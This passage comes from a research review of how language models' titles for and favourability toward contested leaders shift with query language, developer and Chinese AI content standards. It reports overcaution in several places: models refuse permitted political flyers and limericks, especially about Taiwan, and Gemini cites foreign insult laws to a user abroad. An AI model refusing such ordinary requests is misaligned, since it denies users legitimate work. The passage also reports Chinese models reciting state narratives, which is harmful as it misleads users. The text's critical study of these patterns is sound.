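| Llama 4 Maverick | +0.09 | +0.02 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.20 | +0.21 |
| Grok 3 Beta | +0.04 | +0.05 |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.13 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3-235B | +0.17 | +0.09 |
| Ministral-8B | +0.48 | +0.34 |

All eight models were more favourable to authoritarian leaders in Mandarin, as Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues emphasise, but most were also more favourable to democratic leaders. On average, scores rose by 0.17 for authoritarian leaders and 0.10 for democratic leaders, so about three fifths of the increase for authoritarian leaders seems to reflect a general tendency to rate leaders more favourably in Mandarin. Scores from Gemini and Grok rose slightly more for democratic leaders. DeepSeek V3 shows the clearest selective shift, since its scores rose only for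 authoritarian leaders.

The shifts are also modest, except for those of Ministral, a small model. Claude's shift of 0.19 for authoritarian leaders is a little over a quarter of the distance between neighbouring answers on the four-point scale. Claude and Grok refused many questions, so their results are less reliable. Each model also answered each question only once per language.

The averages do not show how individual leaders scored. If Lai Ching-te's score rose in Mandarin along with everyone else's, that would not show whether the model described him as holding an office.

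*Do language models favor their home countries?* (Chang, Weener and colleagues, 2025) reported separate scores for six leaders. In March 2025, DeepSeek, GPT-4o, Grok and Mistral rated Emmanuel Macron, Zelensky, Putin, Donald Trump, Joe Biden and Xi on a five-point scale, overall and on subjects such as human rights. All four models rated Macron, Biden and Zelensky positively and Putin and Trump negatively. GPT-4o, Grok and Mistral also rated Xi negatively, while DeepSeek rated him mostly favourably, though lower than Macron.

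Chang and colleagues also asked DeepSeek and GPT-4o the questions in simplified and traditional Chinese. Xi's ratings were higher in Chinese than in English, and DeepSeek rated him particularly well in simplified characters. But GPT-4o rated Biden lower in both Chinese scripts than in English. The survey did not include Russian, which would have been more interesting for Zelensky and Putin.

### Results for Russian, Spanish and smaller languages

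The largest study of individual figures is *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators*, by Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024). They asked 19 models about 3,991 political figures in up to six official languages of the United Nations, including Russian and Spanish. They first asked the model to describe the person, as in "Tell me about Edward Snowden". They then showed the description to the same model in a new conversation and asked what the writer probably thought of the person, from very negative to very positive.

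The first stage resembles an ordinary request for information and gives the model no title to copy. The second stage is weaker because the model rated its own text, using the language of the description. If a model rated identical praise "positive" in English and "very positive" in Russian, the descriptions themselves would seem to differ. Waight and colleagues reduced this problem by translating both answers into one language before comparing them.

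Buyl and colleagues labelled each figure with tags, such as support for the European Union or opposition to China's government, and averaged the ratings for each tag in each language. They then subtracted the tag's average across all languages and the language's average across all tags. The second subtraction removes differences in how favourably figures are rated overall in each language, so the results show which figures are rated more favourably than others in a given language.

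In Russian, the models were relatively favourable to figures tagged as pro-Russian or as critics of the United States and the European Union. In Chinese, they favoured supporters of the People's Republic and rated its critics very poorly. The Spanish results closely resembled the English and French ones, and in all three languages the models favoured figures associated with human rights, equality and the environment. This fits the earlier expectation that Spanish would change a leader's title less than Russian would.

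However, these averages partly mix the effect of language with the effect of the models' origin. Buyl and colleagues tested each model only in the languages it supported, so different groups of models answered in Russian and Spanish. Three of the 19 models came from Russian organisations, so some of the Russian result could reflect which models were tested in that language.

Waight and colleagues looked beyond the large languages and studied 37 countries. For each country, they asked roughly 134 questions about its leaders and institutions, once in English and once in the country's main language. They compared the results with the country's score on the World Press Freedom Index. The less free a country's press, the more often the answer in its own language was the more favourable one. In the countries with the freest press, answers in the local language were about as favourable as those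 in English, or less so. The pattern held when they used Chinese or Spanish instead of English.

Waight and colleagues acknowledge that this is only a correlation. Many countries with little press freedom, such as Turkmenistan and Tajikistan, also have languages with little text online. A model that writes a language poorly might produce bland, polite descriptions, which a judge could rate as more favourable. The researchers' case that state-controlled news is responsible depends more on their separate experiments with training data.

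Most of the contested leaders also come from outside the 37 countries. Waight and colleagues chose languages with at least 70% of their speakers in one country, so that the country's press would be the main source of text. That rule excludes Spanish, and therefore Venezuela. Russia isn't among the 37 either, and China appears only as a reference point. Ukraine is included, but the study compares Ukrainian with English there, and Zelensky's title seems most likely to change in Russian.

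The website's rerun of this test, *Cross-National Audit*, found the same relationship with press freedom in newer models. Refusal rates varied even more than in the Chinese test, from 2.5% of questions for GPT-5.5 to 33.6% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. When a model refuses a third of the questions, its answers may not be typical of how it treats leaders.

### Separating the language from the developer

Buyl and colleagues also compared Chinese models prompted in Chinese with American models prompted in English. The American models gave much higher ratings to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, while the Chinese models gave higher ratings to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. Because both the model and the language differed, this comparison doesn't show how changing only the language would affect the ratings. Measuring that requires asking every model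 every question in every language.

In *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked five Chinese models, five American models and one French model how far they agreed with seven statements about disputes between the United States and China. The statement on Taiwan was that a formal American commitment to defend the island would do more to preserve stability than to undermine it. The researchers gave each model every statement 64 times in each language, with small changes to the surrounding instructions. They also gave it a reversed version 64 times, in which the commitment would do more to undermine stability.

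The reversal deals with models that agree with whatever they read. Guey and colleagues scored answers from −2 to +2 and adjusted the signs so that negative numbers always favoured China. If *a* is the score for the original statement and *r* the score for the reversed one, then

net position = (*a* + *r*) / 2

swing = |*a* − *r*| / 2

A model that agrees with both versions of the Taiwan statement gets +1 for the first and −1 for the second. Its net position is 0 and its swing is 1, which indicates a tendency to agree but no view on Taiwan. Mistral's model agreed more readily than any other, yet its net position was almost exactly neutral. A title audit has a similar problem when models repeat whichever title the question uses.

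All 11 models shifted towards China when the language changed from English to Mandarin, by an average of 0.84 points on the four-point range (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 1.06). Across both languages, the Chinese models averaged −0.75 and the American ones +0.12, a difference of 0.87 points, which is almost the same size as the language shift.

The two effects also seem to be additive, with very little interaction. Applying the average shift to both groups gives the following approximate positions.

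| Models | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| American | +0.54 | −0.30 |
| Chinese | −0.33 | −1.16 |

By this calculation, an American model answering in Mandarin is about as favourable to China as a Chinese model answering in English. But language and origin together account for only about 18% of the variation in the answers. Much of the rest comes from the topic and from differences between models in the same group.

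Guey and colleagues repeated the test in Portuguese to check whether any language other than English would produce a shift, for instance because models reason less well in it. The average shift towards China was only 0.12, and three of the 11 models did not shift towards China. Most of the Mandarin effect therefore seems specific to Mandarin.

Taiwan had the largest origin gap of the seven topics, at 1.50 points, compared with 0.14 for the international role of the dollar. This agrees with the evidence on Lai's title, where the developer's country mattered more than the language. But the Taiwan result rests on a single statement about American defence policy. Repeating that statement 64 times gives a precise measure of the model's answer to it, but doesn't show how the model would respond to a different statement. A model could describe a defence commitment as destabilising and still call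 Lai "president", as many Americans who oppose such a commitment do.

Guey and colleagues included two models from OpenAI but only one from each of the other developers. They caution that a model's origin can't be separated from other differences between companies, such as model size and post-training methods.

In *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, Lim and Röttger (2026) asked models for longer pieces of writing. They took 60 political issues from American and Chinese news and inserted each into 100 requests, such as for a letter to the user's boss or the plot of a novel. With three framings and two languages, this gave 36,000 prompts per model. Another model classified each piece on a five-point scale from entirely favourable to entirely critical, with a separate category for refusals.

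On issues concerning China, entirely favourable pieces were much more common in Chinese. Their share rose from 10.9% to 30.2% for DeepSeek-V3, from 6.3% to 29.5% for Qwen-3, from 6.0% to 22.1% for GPT-4o-mini and from 7.0% to 16.7% for Llama 3.3. Their share also rose on issues concerning the United States, by five to eight percentage points, so this could again be general warmth in Chinese. But the American issues are an imperfect control because they include China's cooperation with Russia against the United States, and a favourable piece on that subject favours Beijing.

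To compare the effects of language and origin, Lim and Röttger used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of proportions are. For distributions *P* and *Q*, it is

JSD(*P*, *Q*) = H(½*P* + ½*Q*) − ½H(*P*) − ½H(*Q*)

where H is entropy, a measure of how evenly the answers spread over the categories. Identical distributions score zero. The average was 0.0663 for a change of language and 0.0559 for a change between American and Chinese models. Language therefore mattered slightly more overall, but the two are close, as they were for Guey and colleagues.

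Language had a larger effect than the model's origin on many issues concerning China, including Xi's approach to governance, while origin had the larger effect on most issues concerning the United States. American policy on Taiwan was among the five American issues on which DeepSeek and Qwen changed most between languages, but it wasn't in the top five for either American model.

### US government tests of Chinese official narratives

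The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has run similar tests. In September 2025, CAISI reported that three DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as four American models. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with such narratives in 5% of English answers and 12% of Chinese ones.

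The gap was larger for Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. CAISI found that its answers agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese and 7% in English, with minimal agreement in Spanish and Arabic. Like Guey and colleagues' Portuguese test, the Spanish and Arabic results suggest that switching from English to another language does not by itself make a model more sympathetic to Beijing. CAISI had expanded its question set since the DeepSeek report, so the Kimi scores can't be compared with the earlier ones.

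CAISI has a stake in what its tests find. When it published the DeepSeek results, the Secretary of Commerce used them to argue that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. This calls for caution about the comparison between countries, but it's hard to see how it would produce a gap between one Chinese model's answers in English and Chinese. CAISI's more recent reports, on DeepSeek V4 Pro (May 2026) and GLM-5.2 (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026), cover capabilities, costs or security and give no scores for official narratives.

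These results seem to conflict with those of Reporters Without Borders, whose testers got almost identical answers from Chinese chatbots in four languages. The choice of questions may explain the difference. A prompt about an imprisoned journalist may trigger a standard reply in any language, while a broader set of questions includes many for which the company never scripted an answer, so the language of the prompt can affect the response more. The products also differ, since Reporters Without Borders did not test Kimi.

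CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* reports that when testers asked about human rights, opposition or minorities in other countries, some Chinese models recited Beijing's positions and occasionally stopped mentioning the country they were asked about. Kimi did this in about a third of its answers on sensitive topics and DeepSeek in about a quarter. Substantial insertions of these positions appeared in 24% of English answers and were more than twice as common when testers switched languages. If a question about Nicolás Maduro or Edmundo González produced such a reply, auditors comparing titles would have to count it as a refusal.

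### When a warmer answer means a different title

Favourability and titles can vary independently. When Chang and colleagues asked DeepSeek to rate Xi, it wrote that "under President Xi Jinping's leadership, China's future will be even brighter". A critic of Xi could also call him "President" in a sentence about censorship. Most of the leaders in these studies have a title that almost nobody disputes, so a model can describe them much more or less favourably without changing their titles.

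A neutral answer can also contain a lesser title, as in this invented example: "Lai Ching-te, leader of the Taiwan region, trained as a doctor and entered politics in the 1990s." A judge asked how positively this sentence portrays Lai would probably call it neutral. Changing the title to "president of Taiwan" would leave the score much the same, but it would reverse what the sentence implies about whether his office exists.

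In English, DeepSeek gave Taiwan and Japan the highest ratings of the seven places and organisations in Chang and colleagues' survey. Yet DeepSeek's chatbot has used the phrase "the Taiwan region of China". Beijing's official position is that Taiwan's people are compatriots, so a model could follow that position by describing Taiwan favourably while denying that it has a president.

A model's attitude to Beijing probably predicts which title it gives Lai better than its attitude to Lai does. The shift towards China in Mandarin is some reason to expect more lesser and attributed titles in that language, but we cannot estimate how many from it. A model could move 0.84 points on questions about trade, Xinjiang and the South China Sea and still write "President Lai" every time.

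Favourability and choice of title should be more closely connected when the title is itself an insult. An answer that calls Maduro a "dictator" or Zelensky the "head of the Kyiv regime" will nearly always score as unfavourable. If a model's answers about Maduro were equally favourable in English and Spanish, it would probably use "dictator" at similar rates in both. But similar rates wouldn't show that the answers were equally favourable, because a model can criticise Maduro at length and call him "president" throughout.

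Waight and colleagues translated the answers before the judges saw them, and their website used Google Translate. That is reasonable for judging overall tone, which translation usually preserves, but a study of titles should use the original answers.

Testing the connection between titles and favourability directly would take little work. A researcher could take a few hundred answers about contested leaders that already have favourability scores, code the titles by hand, and check how well one predicts the other. Chang and colleagues ran a comparable experiment on false claims. They told DeepSeek and GPT-4o how favourably to regard a leader, then asked whether the models agreed with flattering and hostile falsehoods about that person. Higher favourability reliably increased agreement with the flattering claims, but its effect on the hostile ones was weaker and less consistent. The same method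 could test whether a model told to regard Zelensky unfavourably stops calling him "president" or only criticises him more.

### Answers that could be coded again

Some of these studies would be more useful for studying titles than their published scores alone, because the models wrote whole sentences about named leaders. The table compares the material from these studies.

| Study | What the models wrote | Main difficulty for a title count |
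|---|---|---|
| Buyl and colleagues | descriptions of 3,991 people in up to six languages | one description per model and language, from 2024 |
| Waight and colleagues | answers about leaders and institutions, on a browsable website | some questions may already contain a title |
| Lim and Röttger | letters, reports and stories on 60 issues | leaders appear only where the model mentions them |
| Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues | short reasons for each rating of a leader | the model has just had to approve or disapprove |
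| Guey and colleagues | mostly a choice from four options | almost no text in which a title could appear |

Lim and Röttger's prompts would yield a large sample. They include 300 prompts per issue in each language, so four models would produce 1,200 English and 1,200 Chinese pieces about American policy on Taiwan. The requests name no leader, but many of the pieces would probably mention the island's president or government. A model may choose titles differently for a novel's plot than for a report, but the comparison would still be fair because the same 100 requests appear in both languages.

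Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues collected reasons that are shorter but more focused. They asked eight models 39 questions, so there should be up to 312 reasons about Lai in each language. They have released their code, so someone could also ask current models the same questions.

The descriptions that Buyl and colleagues published are the best starting point for a title audit. Their question identifies each person only by name, as such an audit requires, and the answers are in English, Chinese, Russian and Spanish. The list of people comes from a 2020 database, so it probably lacks Delcy Rodríguez and González, but it should include prominent figures such as Zelensky, Maduro and Alexander Lukashenko. Because there is only one description of each person per model and language, a coder could not measure how much a model's answers vary when the question is repeated, but could count how many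 models use a plain title in English and a lesser one in Russian, and how many do the reverse.

That count would test the prediction that models call Zelensky "president" less often in Russian than in English, and Lukashenko more often. The collection includes models from the Russian companies Yandex and Sberbank, so a coder could also check whether they differ from American models answering in the same language. The models date from 2024, and much of their training text probably predates Moscow's claim that Zelensky's term had expired, so finding no difference would be weak evidence about current models.

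## What state content rules require

Chinese rules for AI services forbid broad categories of content, such as incitement to separatism, and each company must work out which answers would break the rules. None of the rules prescribes a title for Lai Ching-te or any other leader. The phrase "leader of the Taiwan region" appears instead in older instructions for journalists.

### The Interim Measures

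The Cyberspace Administration of China (the country's internet regulator) and six other government bodies issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* in July 2023, and the measures took effect on 15 August. Article 4 requires AI services to uphold "Core Socialist Values". In the Chinese text, it bans content that incites people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system, endangers national security and interests, or harms the national image. It also bans inciting separatism and undermining national unity and social stability, along with terrorism, ethnic hatred, pornography and "false and harmful information". Under the same article, providers must take effective measures to make their output more accurate and reliable.

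None of the 24 articles mentions Taiwan, a president or terminology, so a company has to decide for itself whether "President Lai" undermines national unity. Since Beijing holds that the office cannot exist, a cautious company would avoid the title.

The accuracy duty rules out some alternatives, such as claiming that Beijing already governs Taiwan. "The leader of the Taiwan region is Lai Ching-te" satisfies both duties more easily, because it correctly names the person in power without implying that Taiwan is a state.

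The Measures cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. They exempt companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public there. Officials repeated this exemption in published answers to reporters. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in mainland China, so the Measures don't govern ChatGPT's answers about Lai.

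The effect of the rules on Chinese chatbots used abroad is less clear. The Measures would not apply to a separate version for foreigners, so a company could give that version fewer restrictions. But many companies offer much the same product at home and abroad, and maintaining two versions costs money. The exemption also doesn't cover other Chinese laws. Article 103 of the Criminal Law makes inciting separatism a crime, and the company's managers usually live in China.

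The exemption also doesn't undo a model's training. If a company trains a model for its mainland service and then publishes the weights, anyone who downloads them gets a model shaped by the Measures, even if they run it where the Measures don't apply.

### How the duty becomes a test

Article 17 requires a security assessment for services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, describes TC260-003, *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2024), as the yardstick for that assessment. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, published the document in February of that year. Under it, a company tests its service or hires someone else to do so, then submits a report when it registers the service with the regulator. If the company does its own assessment, its legal representative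 must sign the report, along with the people responsible for the assessment as a whole and for its legal part.

The national standard GB/T 45654-2025, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2025), succeeded this document on 1 November 2025. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology translated the Chinese text into English as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026). Baidu, Alibaba, DeepSeek and MiniMax, the companies behind four of the five Chinese chatbots in NewsGuard's 2025 audit, helped draft the standard. Tencent is not listed as a drafter.

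Both texts list the same 31 risks. Eight, including incitement to separatism, are mainly political and closely follow Article 4. Nine concern discrimination, five concern commercial violations such as copyright infringement, and seven concern harm to individuals. The last two are inaccuracy and unhelpfulness in sensitive services such as medicine. The table compares the main requirements.

| Requirement | TC260-003 (2024) | GB/T 45654-2025 |
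|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | at least 10,000 entries, updated weekly | the same |
| Questions for testing answers | at least 2,000, updated monthly | the same, covering every language the service supports |
| Questions the model should refuse | at least 500 | the same, covering every supported language |
| Questions the model should answer | at least 500 | the same, covering every supported language |
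| Acceptable answers | at least 90% | at least 90% |
| Refusals of questions it should refuse | at least 95% | at least 95% |
| Refusals of questions it should answer | at most 5% | at most 5% |
| Illegal or unhealthy content in a training source | at most 5% | at most 5% |
| Information that China blocks online | barred from training | no such clause |

Some of these numbers are more binding than others. The 2025 standard's main text contains the 90% pass rate and the 5% limit for training sources. The list sizes, the two refusal rates and the 31 risks are in appendices labelled as reference material. In TC260-003, the risks were binding, but the list sizes were only recommendations.

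The "T" in "GB/T" marks a recommended national standard, which companies may in principle ignore. But they need to register their services, and the standard's introduction lists supporting registration as one of its purposes. CSET considers it unclear how far the government can enforce the stricter provisions, because Chinese companies compete fiercely and update their models quickly.

The 90% pass rate applies to the model's raw output, before any other software processes it. If a company's testers count "President Lai" as a violation, the company can't pass by adding a filter to a model that freely writes that title and has to change the model itself. This would help explain why downloaded Chinese models still give Beijing's position when they run without the company's filters.

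But the thresholds are too loose to explain why Chinese chatbots reject Lai's title so reliably. A company needs at least 50 questions about separatism among its 2,000 test questions. If it tests the model on 1,000 of them drawn at random, about 25 should be about separatism. A 90% pass rate allows 100 bad answers, so the model could fail all 25 and still pass.

The refusal test similarly allows some failures. At least 20 of the 500 questions that the model should refuse must concern separatism, or about 12 in a sample of 300. The model can answer up to 15 of the 300 and still reach 95%. The separatism figure is a minimum, and a company may include many more questions on Taiwan. The ban in Article 4 also has no 10% allowance, so a company that passed the test could still get into trouble over one widely shared screenshot.

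The standard requires a model to refuse questions that are obviously extreme or that obviously try to elicit illegal content, and to answer all others. The questions it should answer must include some on China's political system, image, geography and history, among other subjects. "Who is Taiwan's president?" is neither extreme nor an obvious attempt to elicit illegal content, so blocking it seems contrary to the standard. Kimi's filter, which blocked some neutral questions about the Republic of China's institutions, was stricter than these texts require, and the blocking of Qwen3 Max's answers may have been too.

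China still had no comprehensive AI law in late 2026, so the Measures and the standards remained the main rules for what chatbots may write. Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 added an article on AI. The article provides for research support and stronger safety oversight but contains no rule on political terminology.

### Where the titles come from

The *Opinions on the Correct Use of Taiwan-related Propaganda Terms*, a set of instructions for the media whose current version dates from March 2016, specifies which titles to use. It strictly forbids "President of the Republic of China" as a title for Taiwan's leader. Writers may instead use "leader of the Taiwan authorities" (台湾当局领导人) or "leader of the Taiwan region" (台湾地区领导人). The document also replaces "presidential election" with "election for leader of the Taiwan region", or "Taiwan general election" for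 short.

The instructions rename institutions in the same way. The Presidential Office becomes the "office of the leader of the Taiwan authorities", and the Legislative Yuan, Taiwan's parliament, becomes the "legislative body of the Taiwan region". Writers who can't avoid an institution's real name have to put it in quotation marks. Broadcasters, whose listeners can't hear quotation marks, have to say "so-called" (所谓) before it. Both practices appear in chatbots' answers. Qwen put scare quotes around "legislators", and Taiwan's National Security Bureau quoted a chatbot answer that used the phrase "so-called head of state".

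For other officials with posts in "national" institutions, the instructions suggest "Taiwan political figure" or "Mr" or "Ms" with the name. A coder who treats a missing title as neutral could therefore overlook wording that follows Beijing's guidance. Calling Taiwan's foreign minister "Mr Lin" may be as deliberate as calling Lai "leader of the Taiwan region".

The passages on titles tell writers to use another term for Taiwan's president, not to announce that Taiwan has no president. Yuanbao's denial that the office exists resembles a government spokesman's reply to a journalist. A model that had learned only the press terminology would probably use the lesser title without comment.

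In July 2017, Xinhua, the state news agency, sent its editorial departments and its domestic and foreign bureaus a revised list with similar aims, which added 57 terms to the original 45, according to Asia Times. The list describes Taiwan as officially a province but accepts "Taiwan region" or plain "Taiwan" out of consideration for the feelings of people there. According to the Macau Daily Times' *Xinhua style guide stresses power over Taiwan, HK and Macau*, the list had 38 rules on Taiwan, and other Chinese media use Xinhua as a reference.

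Much of Xinhua's list is ordinary house style. The July 2019 revision first bans insulting words for disabled people, then covers exaggerated product claims and nicknames for film stars. The China Project's *Here are all the words Chinese state media has banned* (2017) describes Xinhua as working partly as an ordinary news agency, though the Communist Party founded it in 1931 to be its voice.

Neither set of instructions is directly legally binding on AI services. The 2016 instructions concern media usage, Xinhua wrote its list for its own staff, and neither the Measures nor the two standards mention either set. The Measures allow separate rules on using AI in news publishing, so a newspaper that generates articles with a chatbot would still have to follow press terminology.

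The press terms could still influence chatbots indirectly. The 2025 standard requires companies to bring the "data and expressions" in their output closer to scientific common sense and "mainstream perception". It doesn't define mainstream perception, but a Chinese tester would be much more likely to look for it in the mainland press than in Taiwanese newspapers. The mainland press almost always uses "leader of the Taiwan region", so that title is the obvious safe choice for a company.

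The rules and guidance give little reason to change titles for other contested leaders. China deals with Volodymyr Zelensky as Ukraine's president, and calling him 总统 (president) threatens neither Chinese unity nor state power. There is more reason to avoid insults, because the 31 risks include harm to a person's reputation. A cautious company might avoid calling Nicolás Maduro a "dictator" for that reason, or because the word could embarrass Beijing.

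### One question, from training data to filter

Suppose a Chinese company is building a chatbot and wants it to handle the question "台湾总统是谁？" ("Who is Taiwan's president?"). It has to make several decisions that could affect the answer, and the standard leaves most of them to the company's judgment.

The company first decides which websites to learn from. Before collecting a site's text, it checks a random sample and must reject the whole site if more than 5% of the sample contains illegal or unhealthy information. For example, if 8% of a Taiwanese newspaper's articles contain the words "President Lai" and the company counts the title as undermining national unity, it has to leave out the entire newspaper, including the sports pages.

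TC260-003 barred training on information blocked in China, which includes several Taiwanese news sites. The current standard has dropped that clause. It requires a reasonable mix of domestic and foreign sources but gives no ratio. CSET's translator notes that "foreign" here includes Taiwan.

The company must then filter everything it has collected, a stage that a companion standard covers in more detail. In the introduction to its translation of the draft, *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*, CSET explains that the standard's idea of safety includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule and unflattering portrayals of China. Each article that the filter removes for using "president" makes the finished model less likely to use that title.

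Employees who write or rate sample answers in post-training must be trained in the relevant laws, and a second person must approve every example that teaches the model about safety. An employee who compares "Lai Ching-te is the president of Taiwan" with "Taiwan is part of China, and the leader of the Taiwan region is Lai Ching-te" will probably prefer the second. No clause requires that choice, but it is unlikely to get the employee into trouble.

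Next, the company adds the question to one of its test banks. If the company treats it as a question to refuse, the finished chatbot will change the subject. If the company treats it as an ordinary question about geography or politics, the chatbot needs an approved answer. Two companies could follow the same standard and choose differently, which may be why DeepSeek and Kimi failed Tseng's questions in different ways.

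Once the chatbot is public, software must check what users type, using keywords or a classifier (a small model that sorts text into categories). Listing 总统 ("president") by itself would also block questions about the presidents of France and the United States, so the company would probably list combinations such as 台湾总统 ("Taiwan president"). Users who repeatedly enter forbidden content can lose access. TC260-003 set the limit at three times in a row or five times in a day, while the current standard lets the company choose.

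If the model runs on the user's phone or computer, the standard explicitly requires a keyword check on the answer as well. For online services, Article 14 of the Measures requires a provider that discovers illegal content to stop generating it and correct the model. Many companies check answers as they appear, which would explain why DeepSeek's answer about Xi Jinping vanished.

The current standard requires question banks to include every language the service supports, so they should cover the same question when a user asks it in English. The standard has no such requirement for the keyword list. A company could therefore comply with a model tested in both languages and a filter that mainly recognises Chinese. That service would probably give the approved title in both languages but block more questions in Chinese.

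NewsGuard found in July 2025 that Chinese chatbots answer similarly in English and Mandarin. The standard that requires testing in every language took effect four months later, and TC260-003 did not require question banks to cover each language. Companies may have prepared early, since the final text had been out since April and several of them had helped write it. They may also have trained their models mostly in Chinese, and the patterns the models learned may have carried over into English.

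### Russian and American rules

In March 2022, Russia made spreading "knowingly false" information about its armed forces a crime punishable by up to 15 years in prison. Like Russia's other main restrictions on discussing the war in Ukraine, the law was not written for AI, but it gives Yandex a strong reason to control what Alice writes about Bucha and may explain some of Alice's refusals. It is a much weaker reason to withhold Zelensky's title, since Kommersant publishes in Moscow under the same law and still uses the title.

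Russian companies may also follow unpublished rules. Guidelines like those in the leaked Yandex data don't appear in any official gazette, so a search of published rules could miss an instruction about Zelensky.

The United States has used its purchasing power instead. In July 2025, Donald Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that tells agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. To be truthful, a model must answer factual questions accurately and acknowledge uncertainty when information is incomplete or contradictory. To meet the neutrality requirement, developers must not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can easily see them.

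The order covers only what the federal government buys and doesn't prescribe titles. It also doesn't tie a model's answers to official recognition, so a model sold to an agency doesn't have to follow the State Department in calling Delcy Rodríguez "head of state." A supplier could defend either "President Lai" or an attributed title as neutral, but would have more trouble defending a model secretly trained to use one in English and the other in Chinese.

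A newer proposal could affect chatbots that the public uses. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, asked for comments on a policy statement about companies that train models to "surreptitiously" distort factual answers for ideological reasons. Calvert (2026), in *Chilling Political Dissent*, calls the premise speculative. He considers it a real problem, by contrast, that models refuse to criticise governments that restrict free expression.

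### Do models apply speech limits abroad?

Calvert was referring to *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), a study by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about content on its platforms. The board tested whether ten models, including one of Meta's, avoid criticising governments that punish criticism at home. Meta funds the board through a trust but had no role in the research.

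The researchers chose five places that actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that have no such laws or rarely enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States). In each place, they picked four targets: a named leader, a high office, an institution and the government as a whole. In March 2026, they sent each model seven requests about each target, five times each. Excluding technical failures, they collected 13,524 answers.

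Two of the requests were for a critical protest flyer and a satirical limerick. Models refused 34% of these when the target was in a restrictive place and 14% when it was in a permissive one. The estimated odds of refusal were 8.6 times as high for the restrictive places, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.8 to 27. The interval is wide partly because there were only ten places.

All the questions were in English, as Fortune (2026) also points out, and came from an Australian internet address. The test therefore can't show a language effect, but it does show that the country in the question can change an answer when the language stays the same. A title audit that compared Xi in Chinese with Zelensky in Russian couldn't separate the effect of language from the effect of country.

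Only some models refused more often for restrictive places than for permissive ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 59% of the flyers and limericks for restrictive places and 16% for permissive ones, while Llama 4 Maverick refused 30% for restrictive places and none for permissive ones. GPT-5.2 refused about a quarter for both groups, and Grok 4 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash refused none. Requests for an opinion instead of a flyer were refused 41% of the time for both groups.

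Taiwan had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten, despite its strong protections for speech. Claude Opus 4.1 refused 82.5% of the flyers and limericks about Taiwanese targets, compared with 47.5% for the other permissive places. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 47.5% and 7.5%. Each Taiwan figure is based on about 40 answers. Sonnet refused to write a flyer against Lai in four of five attempts, once on the grounds that it did not target "specific political figures", but it wrote all five against Trump.

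The Oversight Board's table of Taiwan results seems to have the Google and DeepSeek models swapped. It gives Gemini 3 Flash a 25% refusal rate for Taiwan, but according to the report's text, that model refused no requests about any place. The same row averages about 7% across the five permissive places, which is the text's figure for DeepSeek-V3. The other Google and DeepSeek rows also match the text if they are swapped with each other, and so do the two GPT rows. If the table is wrong, DeepSeek-V3 refused a quarter of the requests about Taiwan and almost none about the other permissive places.

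These refusals don't fit well with the idea that models enforce Beijing's rules. Chinese law doesn't protect Lai from mockery, and Chinese state media criticise him constantly. A model that had absorbed Beijing's position should readily write a flyer against him but refuse to call him "president". General caution about a dangerous dispute better explains the Taiwan results. The board collected whole answers rather than titles, but the flyers and limericks that models did write about "Lai Ching-te" could show which titles they use when the request gives only his name.

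The answers about China look more like those of a model that follows a government's position. All 60 of DeepSeek-V3's yes-or-no opinions about Chinese leaders and institutions favored the government, as did 84% of DeepSeek-R1's 56. R1 did not favor strict governments in general, since only 2% of its answers favored Turkey's.

Some models cited laws when they refused. Gemini 3 Pro declined to write a flyer against Thailand's king, saying it could not violate "lèse-majesté laws", which make insulting the monarch a crime. Those laws did not bind a user in Australia who asked an American company's model for a flyer. The board could not determine why the model refused, and it warns that a model's stated reasons are unreliable evidence. The model might have learned from Thai news reports that people avoid such criticism, or Google might have trained it to be careful about monarchs.

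A match between a rule and an answer is weak evidence that the rule caused the answer. When DeepSeek denies that Taiwan has a president, its answer fits Article 4, and the company had a duty to avoid separatist content. But the model might have given the same answer just from training on mainland newspapers. Academia Sinica's chatbot named Xi Jinping as president even though Chinese content rules did not bind its Taiwanese developer.

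## Experiments and source data on why answers change with language

Pretraining text, post-training, filters and retrieval can each make a leader's title change with the query language, but they predict different patterns.

| Explanation | If the query language changes | If the developer changes |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | the title follows the press that dominates in that language or script | little changes, provided both developers used similar web text |
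| Post-training | an approved answer mostly carries over, but weakens where examples were scarce | the title can change in every language |
| Filters | refusals depend on which languages and spellings the word list covers | refusals change with the company, and vanish when users run the weights themselves |
| Retrieval | the title follows the pages fetched, and the difference disappears with search off | the title depends on the search engine and on which sites it can open |

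Researchers have tested parts of all four, though not with titles. They measured favourability, agreement with a government's position or resemblance to censored text, so any conclusion about titles is an inference from their results.

### State-coordinated media in the training data

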